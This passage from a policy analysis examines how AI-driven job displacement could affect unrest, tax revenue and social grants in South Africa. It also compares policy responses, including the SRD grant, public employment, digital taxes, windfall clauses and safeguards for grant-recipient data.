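The best evidence that automation changes politics comes from elections in rich countries. *We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) studied 14 Western European countries between 1993 and 2016. The study measured each region's exposure to industrial robots based on its initial mix of industries, and used the spread of robots in other countries to rule out local causes. Support for nationalist and radical-right parties rose more where exposure was higher. Exposed workers were also less satisfied with their government and with democracy.

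Some workers turn away from politics instead. *Engaged robots, disengaged workers* (Gonzalez‐Rostani, 2024) found that people exposed to technological change in several rich democracies were less likely to feel close to any party. So even in Europe, a forecaster cannot assume that displaced workers will actively oppose the government.

Fewer voters in South Africa or Kenya than in Europe have jobs that are prone to automation. A European machinist who loses his job also loses the security that most people around him have, while most South African adults have no job to lose. Robots displace workers in factory towns, where neighbours lose their jobs together and vote in the same district, but clerks are scattered across large cities.

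The European result also depends on there being a nationalist party that can win over disappointed workers. In much of Africa, voters choose more by region, ethnicity or loyalty to a liberation movement, and in some countries an election cannot remove the government. Titelman and Prieto (2024) note in *The robots are coming for our jobs* that little research exists on technological anxiety and politics in middle- and low-income countries. Until there is more, the European studies are better evidence that automation can affect votes than of which party would gain in South Africa or Kenya.

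### A small group that may matter, and a large one that has not revolted

In the central case, AI displaces about 170,000 South African workers, or 4 in every 1,000 adults. Their political influence could be out of proportion to their number. Most live in cities, near newspapers, courts and government offices. They have finished school and know how to run a meeting or write a petition. Many also support relatives, who would share their anger. If only 2% of them marched to Parliament on the same day, the crowd of 3,400 would be large enough to lead the evening news.

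A televised protest march is far from a threat to the state. Educated workers who lose their jobs also have more ways to recover, including savings and contacts, and some will emigrate. Graduates and school-leavers who never get a first office job are the group most like the young Tunisians and Egyptians of 2010, but they are harder to count than laid-off workers, and the group forms more slowly.

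South Africa is the strongest evidence against a simple link between unemployment and collapse. The official rate was above 30% in 2001 and is above 33% today. In the years between, the country held regular elections, its courts kept working and no insurgency appeared. Social grants probably helped by keeping many jobless households from destitution. Elections also gave people a way to express discontent. In 2024 the African National Congress, which had governed since the end of apartheid, won only about 40% of the vote and had to share power.

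South Africa has not been peaceful, though. In July 2021 the authorities jailed the former president Jacob Zuma for contempt of court. His supporters' protests turned into looting across two provinces, and more than 350 people died before the army and police regained control. Unemployment had been high for two decades, so it cannot explain the timing, but it may help explain why so many people with no interest in Zuma joined the looting. High unemployment seems to make unrest spread further once something else has started it.

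### How to state a conditional forecast

A forecast of unrest should start from how often such events have happened before. The outcome here is a single outbreak of rioting in South Africa that kills at least 50 people. Between 1997 and 2025, there were two, in 2008 and 2021. That is 2 in 29 years, or 6.9% a year. The chance of at least one in the five years from 2027 to 2031 is then:

1 − (1 − 2/29)⁵ = 30%

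This base rate is rough. With a threshold of 100 deaths, only the 2021 unrest counts, and the five-year chance falls to 16%. Two events are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. When both count, a standard calculation for rare events gives a 90% range of about 6% to 66% for the five-year chance.

The next step is to adjust the base rate for AI. Campante and Chor estimate that when unemployment was about six percentage points higher, the chance of a change of national leader was about 36% higher. Their estimate includes peaceful elections and does not show that unemployment caused the changes, so it supports only a rough adjustment: raising the base rate by about 6% of its value for each additional point of unemployment. Because educated city workers may have a disproportionate effect on unrest, the last column triples this adjustment.

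| Case | Rise in official unemployment by 2031 | Chance of a deadly riot, simple adjustment | Chance with the adjustment tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further AI | 0 points | 30% | 30% |
| Slow | 0.1 | 30% | 31% |
| Central | 0.5 | 31% | 33% |
| Fast | 2.2 | 34% | 42% |
| Near-complete | 7.0 | 43% | 68% |

In the central case, AI adds between one and three percentage points. The figures for the near-complete case are the least reliable, because they are extrapolated from ordinary times to a shock that no country has experienced.

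Since nobody can observe AI's own effect on jobs, the forecast needs a visible condition, such as the 40% relative fall in advertisements for clerks that would prompt a revision of the jobs forecast. On the earlier assumptions, such a fall raises the chance of fast displacement from 25% to 67%, and its absence lowers the chance to 13%. Averaging the central and fast rows with those weights gives a pair of forecasts:

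- If advertisements for clerks fall by 40% relative to those for drivers, guards and electricians by the end of 2028, there is about a 36% chance of a riot that kills at least 50 people between 2027 and 2031.
- If they do not, the chance is about 33%.

Only the forecast whose condition comes true is scored. Each forecast also needs a range, and roughly 10% to 65% would be reasonable for both, because most of the uncertainty comes from the base rate rather than from AI.

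The adjustment should differ for other kinds of unrest. Some protest over jobs is nearly certain in South Africa in any five-year period, so predicting its size is more useful than predicting whether it will happen. There have been no insurgencies there since 1997, so the base rate is zero, and the evidence from Afghanistan, Iraq and the Philippines gives no reason to raise the estimate because of unemployment. A country with an active insurgency, such as Mozambique, needs its own base rate.

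No one will be able to tell from South Africa alone whether the gap between 33% and 36% was right. A researcher would need about 4,000 five-year periods of each kind to detect a difference that small with reasonable reliability, and the world has fewer than 200 countries.

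## Using the forecast in public policy and AI governance

When an American AI system takes over a clerk's work in Johannesburg, South Africa loses the taxes on her wages, while another country taxes most of the AI company's profit. Under most tax treaties, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a fixed presence there, such as an office, and selling software over the internet doesn't normally count as one. Governments of countries with mass unemployment may therefore have to support more people with less revenue.

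### What a lost formal job costs the state

The loss depends heavily on what the job paid. The table applies South Africa's 2025/26 tax rates to two workers. It assumes they spend only half their take-home pay on goods that carry the 15% value-added tax (VAT), because rent, taxi fares and many basic foods don't.

| Rand per year | Call-centre agent earning 7,000 a month | Clerk earning 15,000 a month |
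|---|---|---|
| Income tax | 0 | 15,200 |
| Unemployment insurance and skills levy | 2,500 | 5,400 |
| VAT on spending | 5,400 | 10,600 |
| Total | 7,900 | 31,200 |

The agent earns too little to pay income tax, so the state loses only a quarter as much when her job disappears. If all 210,000 formal jobs lost or missing in the central case paid as well as the clerk's, the state would lose about 6.6 billion rand a year.

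South Africa may recover some of that through tax. The clerk's employer saves 183,600 rand a year, including its own contributions, and the government can tax whatever part of the saving stays in the country. It taxes company profits at 27%. The AI prices below are invented.

| Who gains when AI replaces the clerk | Tax on the gain, rand | Net effect on the state, rand |
|---|---|---|
| The employer, which pays 20,000 for AI | 44,200 | +13,000 |
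| Mostly the AI company, which charges the employer 140,000 | 11,800 | −19,400 |
| Local customers, through lower prices, with AI at 20,000 | 10,700 | −20,500 |
| A foreign client, which moves the work to its own chatbot | 0 | −31,200 |

In the first row, the state gains from the loss of a job because South Africa taxes profits more heavily than a clerk's pay. It gains only if the employer is profitable and does not shift the profit abroad. The state breaks even if AI costs the employer about 68,000 rand a year, and loses money above that. Competition between AI suppliers therefore matters to the treasury as well as to employers. VAT on imported software makes little difference, since most businesses can reclaim it. When export jobs are lost, the state recovers none of the lost revenue, however cheap AI becomes.

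### A grant for people without work

Most safety nets in poorer countries protect people who have or had a formal job. According to the World Bank, three out of four people in low-income countries receive nothing if they lose their work. It recommends benefits that follow workers from job to job, such as Rwanda's EjoHeza, a savings scheme that millions of informal workers have joined by mobile phone. Such benefits would help a clerk who becomes a trader, but not a school-leaver who has never been hired and has no earnings to save.

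South Africa's Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant does reach that school-leaver. The government introduced it in 2020 as a temporary pandemic measure for unemployed adults with little or no income. About 8 million people now receive 370 rand a month (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). This year's allocation is 35.6 billion rand (GroundUp, 2026, *South Africa*).

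Köhler, Stanwix and Bhorat (2026) tested whether the grant discourages work. They followed the same people through surveys in 2021 and 2022 and used changes in eligibility to compare those who gained or lost the grant with those who did not. Their summary, Econ3x3's *Promises and limits* (2026), gives these average effects:

| Change in probability, percentage points | Receiving the grant | Losing the grant |
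|---|---|---|
| Searching for a job | +3.4 | −7.1 |
| Having work | +2.2 | Nearly −3 |

The grant seems to help people pay for job search and take the risk of starting a business. But the gain in employment had disappeared by the third quarter in which people received it, while the harm from losing the grant grew over time. *The labour market effects of cash transfers to the unemployed* (2025), which studied the first months of the grant, also found that it increased job search and employment.

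A 2.2-point gain across all 8 million recipients would be 176,000 people, about as many as AI displaces in the central case. That comparison overstates the grant's benefit, even before the effect fades. The study can't show whether recipients found new jobs or took ones that other applicants would have got. Köhler and his colleagues attribute the fading effect to the shortage of jobs and the barriers to self-employment, and want the government to combine the grant with practical help such as start-up support.

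The grant does more to reduce hunger than unemployment. Modelling in J-PAL's *Targeting South Africa's Social Relief of Distress Grant* suggests that it lifts 1.8 million people out of food poverty each month. Two papers from 2026 argued that it had reduced household income and food security. Econ3x3's *Flawed methods lead to dangerous conclusions on SRD lifeline* (2026) replies that these papers rest on a misunderstanding of how the grant works, and that their results mainly show that poor households receive it. The reply is convincing because people qualify for the grant by having almost no income.

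The government has extended the grant to March 2028 and hopes to put a permanent replacement before Cabinet by the end of March 2027, but Damons reports that the plan is pending a ruling from the Supreme Court of Appeal. In January 2025 a lower court struck down several of the rules that keep people off the grant. If that judgment stands, between 3 million and 13 million more people could qualify, and the annual cost could rise to 74 billion rand.

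### Comparing policies across the scenarios

The next table adds costs to the four scenarios for 2031. It assumes that few people move into informal work and that everyone left without work gets either the grant or a half-time public job. Each public job costs the minimum wage of 30.23 rand an hour, plus 25% for materials and supervision. The revenue line uses the clerk's taxes and assumes that none of the employers' savings stay in the country, so it is close to an upper limit on the loss.

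| Billion rand per year | Slow | Central | Fast | Near-complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People left without work | 50,000 | 180,000 | 750,000 | 2.3 million |
| Tax revenue lost, at most | 1.9 | 6.6 | 27 | 84 |
| SRD grant for all of them | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 10 |
| Half-time public job for all of them | 2.0 | 7.1 | 29 | 90 |

**Cash grants** are affordable in every column, mainly because they are small. Even in the near-complete case, the extra grants cost much less than the 38 billion rand that the court ruling could add. The lost revenue is the bigger threat. It would be 84 billion rand, more than twice what the grant costs today. All social grants together take 11.2% of government spending, the same share as 20 years ago, according to Damons (2026), in *South Africa*.

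**Public employment** costs about nine times as much per person, but it creates jobs instead of helping people compete for existing ones, and it gives young people some work experience. The government could plausibly pay for it in the central case, but offering the same job to all 8.5 million people looking for work today would cost about 330 billion rand a year, more than the budget for all social grants.

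**Training** mostly changes who gets a job when vacancies are scarce. A 2017 review of trials in developing countries by the economist David McKenzie found that vocational training put only about two more people in work for every 100 offered it. Which course people take also matters more as AI improves. In the fast case, bookkeeping may be largely automated before a two-year course in it ends, but nurses and electricians would still find work if somebody could pay them.

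**Better electricity and internet connections** would help in the slow and central cases, where many workers could use AI but lack the means. The World Bank (2026) reports that nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa have no reliable electricity and more than two thirds have no dependable internet. These investments take years and have many other uses, so a government can start before it knows which scenario is coming. They may not raise earnings soon, as the Kenyan experiment with an AI business adviser suggests.

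A government can also prepare support now and expand it only if a warning sign appears. The World Bank suggests triggers such as a sharp rise in unemployment claims in one occupation. In South Africa, that trigger would miss people who have never had a job, because they cannot claim unemployment benefits. A lasting 40% fall in job advertisements for clerks, relative to those for drivers and guards, would reveal the problem earlier.

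The Bank also wants such support to have an end date, so that it doesn't become a permanent substitute for work. That is sensible where displaced workers can expect to find another job within a year. In South Africa, where most unemployment is long-term, an end date would mostly cut off people who still can't find work.

### Slowing AI down, or choosing where to speed it up

South African law already slows some automation. Employers who want to dismiss staff because of new technology must consult them, consider alternatives and pay severance, as UNU's *Balancing Job Security and Collective Rights in an Increasingly Automated World* explains. The minimum severance is one week's pay for each year of service. A clerk with eight years' service would get about 28,000 rand, which her employer would recover in roughly two months by no longer paying her wages.

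The rules do nothing for young people whom employers never hire, and may make employers more reluctant to hire them. The World Bank advises against regulations and taxes that make it attractive to replace workers with AI. It reports that businesses in the United States pay less than 5% tax on automation equipment and software, compared with an average of 25% on hiring people for the same tasks. Taxes on the clerk's job come to about 17%. Abolishing the payroll contributions would cut that by only three percentage points, too little to save a job that AI can do cheaply.

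A special tax on AI would be stronger, but it would raise costs for firms that use AI to win customers. It could not protect export jobs, because foreign clients would not pay it.

Governments may find it more useful to choose where to encourage AI. South Africa has plenty of people who could process forms but too few radiologists, so AI that reads medical scans could improve a service without displacing many workers. The World Bank reports that AI imaging allowed clinics in Bangladesh to screen nearly 40% more patients a day for a complication of diabetes. South Africa's government also employs many clerks, whom it can retrain instead of replacing.

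### The World Bank's advice and the risk of dependence

The World Bank generally advises poorer countries to adopt existing AI tools first, then adapt them to local languages and needs, and only later build leading models of their own. The Bank expects adapting to bring the largest benefits. For example, an AI farm adviser that works by voice call on a basic phone could help people who cannot read. Very few countries can afford to build leading models, and the Bank thinks most shouldn't try soon.

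Critics of this path fear that countries which only use AI will pay foreign suppliers forever and lose the jobs that made them richer. Korinek and Stiglitz's argument about cheap labour supports this concern, and the World Bank concedes much of it. A few companies in a few countries control the best models, the chips and the data centres, and the share of notable new models that anyone can download has been falling since 2020. One large freelance platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025.

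But rejecting foreign AI would not bring those freelance jobs back, since the clients are abroad. A national data centre would still need imported chips and employ few people. The Bank's proposal to combine downloadable models with computing centres shared by several countries seems a better protection against a supplier raising its prices. For the treasury, that protection could determine which of the first two rows in the table on who gains applies.

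The advice is weaker on displacement. The Bank says only 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries are open to automation and treats the disruption as narrow. That is reasonable for existing jobs in the near term, but the figure leaves out clerical and factory jobs that these countries hoped to gain.

### Sharing AI profits between countries

If the profits arise abroad, a country can try to tax them, ask for a share or rely on aid.

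| Proposal | Who would pay | Who would decide | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on digital services | Foreign technology companies, or their local customers through higher prices | The government of the country where the customers are | American threats of tariffs |
| OECD plan to share taxing rights | The largest and most profitable multinationals | Governments, through a treaty | It cannot take effect without the United States |
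| Windfall clause | AI companies with enormous profits | The companies, and whoever they choose to distribute the money | It is voluntary |
| Fund for affected countries | Rich governments, AI companies or both | The fund's board | Nobody has to contribute |

Kenya has taxed foreign digital companies since 2021, and its current tax takes about 3% of their sales there. At that rate, South Africa would need about 220 billion rand of foreign AI sales a year to replace the 6.6 billion rand of revenue in the central case. Such taxes are also politically difficult. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

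The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a plan for companies with more than €20 billion in sales. The plan would let the countries where a company's customers live tax a quarter of any profit above 10% of its sales. Suppose an AI company has sales of $100 billion and a profit of $30 billion. Its profit above 10% of sales is $20 billion, so its customers' countries could tax $5 billion. If South Africans account for 0.5% of sales, South Africa could tax $25 million, which would yield less than $7 million at its company tax rate.

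Another weakness of both taxes, for countries that export office work, is that the revenue goes to the places where people buy AI. If an American bank replaces its call centre in Manila with a chatbot, the sale takes place in the United States, and the Philippines gets none of the revenue. Governments are also negotiating a UN tax convention with separate rules for cross-border services, which they aim to finish in 2027. The United States left those talks in February 2025.

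A windfall clause is a promise AI companies would make in advance to give away part of their profits if these became extremely large compared with the world economy. It would not need a treaty. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed it in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). In one illustrative schedule, a company gives away nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and 20% of profits between 1% and 10% of world output.

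With world output at $120 trillion, a company that earned $200 billion would give $0.8 billion, or about 10 cents per person on Earth. A company that earned $2 trillion would give about $170 billion, or $21 per person. South Africa's share would then be about 23 billion rand, nearly two thirds of what the SRD grant costs. The clause is a kind of insurance against something like the near-complete case. It would pay almost nothing in the central case, even though people would already be losing jobs.

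Companies have an incentive to sign while such profits are unlikely and to escape once those profits are close. OpenAI capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to its non-profit parent. It removed the cap when it reorganized in October 2025, and left the non-profit with about a quarter of the shares. For a clause to be binding, somebody outside the company would need the right to enforce it in court.

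The European Union has a fund for workers who lose their jobs to globalization or automation. It normally requires at least 200 dismissals, so an employer that stopped hiring without dismissing anyone would not trigger it. A world fund with the same rule would exclude many of the people most affected by AI in South Africa. Proving that AI caused a loss of work would also be difficult, so the fund might work better if it paid out when an agreed indicator, such as clerical vacancies, fell by a set amount.

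Raising the money would be harder than choosing the rule. The UN fund that compensates poor countries for climate damage had attracted less than $1 billion in pledges three years after governments agreed to create it. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called for a $3 billion fund for AI, but it would pay for skills, data and computing power in poorer countries, not support for people without work.

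### Who is responsible for jobs

The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in July 2024. It covers jobs and skills among many other subjects, and devotes 2025 and 2026 mainly to setting up institutions and helping members write national plans. The Union cannot tax AI companies or make its members follow the strategy. Many members have not yet written a plan. Of the 25 low-income countries the World Bank examined in June 2026, only Rwanda had published a dedicated AI strategy.

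South Africa has no AI policy in force. Cabinet approved a draft for public comment in March 2026, but the communications minister withdrew it a month later because its reference list contained invented sources (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). In July the government decided instead to issue guidelines and let each sector write its own AI strategy (van Rooyen, *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy*, 2026). Sector plans suit banks or hospitals fairly well, but school-leavers who can't find a first job don't belong to any sector yet.

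Van Rooyen (2026) reports in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* that a new draft of the country's AI policy should reach Cabinet by March 2027, with public comment only afterwards. March 2027 is also the target date for the permanent income grant, so ministers could consider the two together, though the departments are drafting them separately.

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarize research each year but may not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments and others, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both can discuss jobs because their remit includes AI's economic effects, but neither has a specific mandate on employment or any money to distribute. The ILO has a mandate on work but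 no power to tax or to move money between countries.

The scientific panel could still help forecasters by publishing a common set of scenarios for jobs in poorer countries, with dates and probabilities, and scoring them later.

### Data that AI companies could publish

AI companies know far more about adoption than any survey does. Anthropic publishes some figures on how people use its models, but researchers comparing countries still rely heavily on estimates of website traffic. Four kinds of data would help most:

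- monthly use by country and broad occupation, including use through other companies' software
- whether a person is working with the AI or a business is running it automatically
- the share of automated tasks that people later correct or redo
- for customer service, the country of the client and the countries where its human agents work

Companies could group the figures so that no customer is identifiable. In the central forecast, local displacement ranges from 1.7 to 5.3 jobs per 1,000 adults when adoption varies between 25% and 80%. If better data narrowed the estimate of adoption to between 40% and 60%, the displacement range would shrink to 2.6 to 4.0 jobs per 1,000 adults.

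Even complete records of AI use would not show who lost a job, so governments also need information from employers. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers making large layoffs whether automation is a reason, and none said yes in the first months. Firms would probably answer more honestly if they were asked how many clerks they hired this year and last year, because they wouldn't have to blame AI.

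### Watching people who receive grants

The systems that deliver grants can also become tools for monitoring poor people. South Africa plans to check grant recipients against other government records through a new data platform, MzansiXchange, and to link recipients to jobs and training. GroundUp reports that the Treasury expects biometric checks and other verification to save 13.1 billion rand over three years. Automated matching could stop fraud and find eligible people who have not applied, but it could also cut off people who are entitled to the money.

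Suppose that 5% of the 8 million recipients do not qualify, and a matching system classifies 98% of people correctly. It will flag 392,000 people who don't qualify and 152,000 who do, so more than a quarter of those it flags will be flagged wrongly. The evidence on losing the grant suggests that many of those wrongly flagged will stop looking for work. Pressure to save money makes such errors more likely. The Institute for Economic Justice, one of the groups behind the court case, calculated in *Latest budget benefits the better-off, squeezes the poor* (2026) that the grants agency would have to quadruple its cancellations and rejections to reach the savings in February's budget.

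If recipients had to prove that they were looking for work, the state would need to monitor them even more, with records of their applications, training and perhaps movements. Campaigners quoted in allAfrica's *South Africa* warn that such conditions could exclude many people who need the grant. The conditions would also achieve little where most unemployed people are already looking for work.

The greater danger is that a government uses the same records for political control. A register of jobless young adults with their faces, addresses and phone numbers would be useful to police after a riot. At least 75 countries were using AI for surveillance by 2019, and the World Bank reports that autocracies and weak democracies tend to import facial recognition after unrest. The technology then helps them suppress later protests. South Africa has independent courts and a data protection law, which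 many countries with similar unemployment lack.

Governments can reduce these risks without giving up digital payments. An official should review each case before a payment stops, and the payment should continue during an appeal. The agency should publish how often its system is wrong. Police should need a court order to search the register, and the law should forbid them to compare photographs of a crowd with it.
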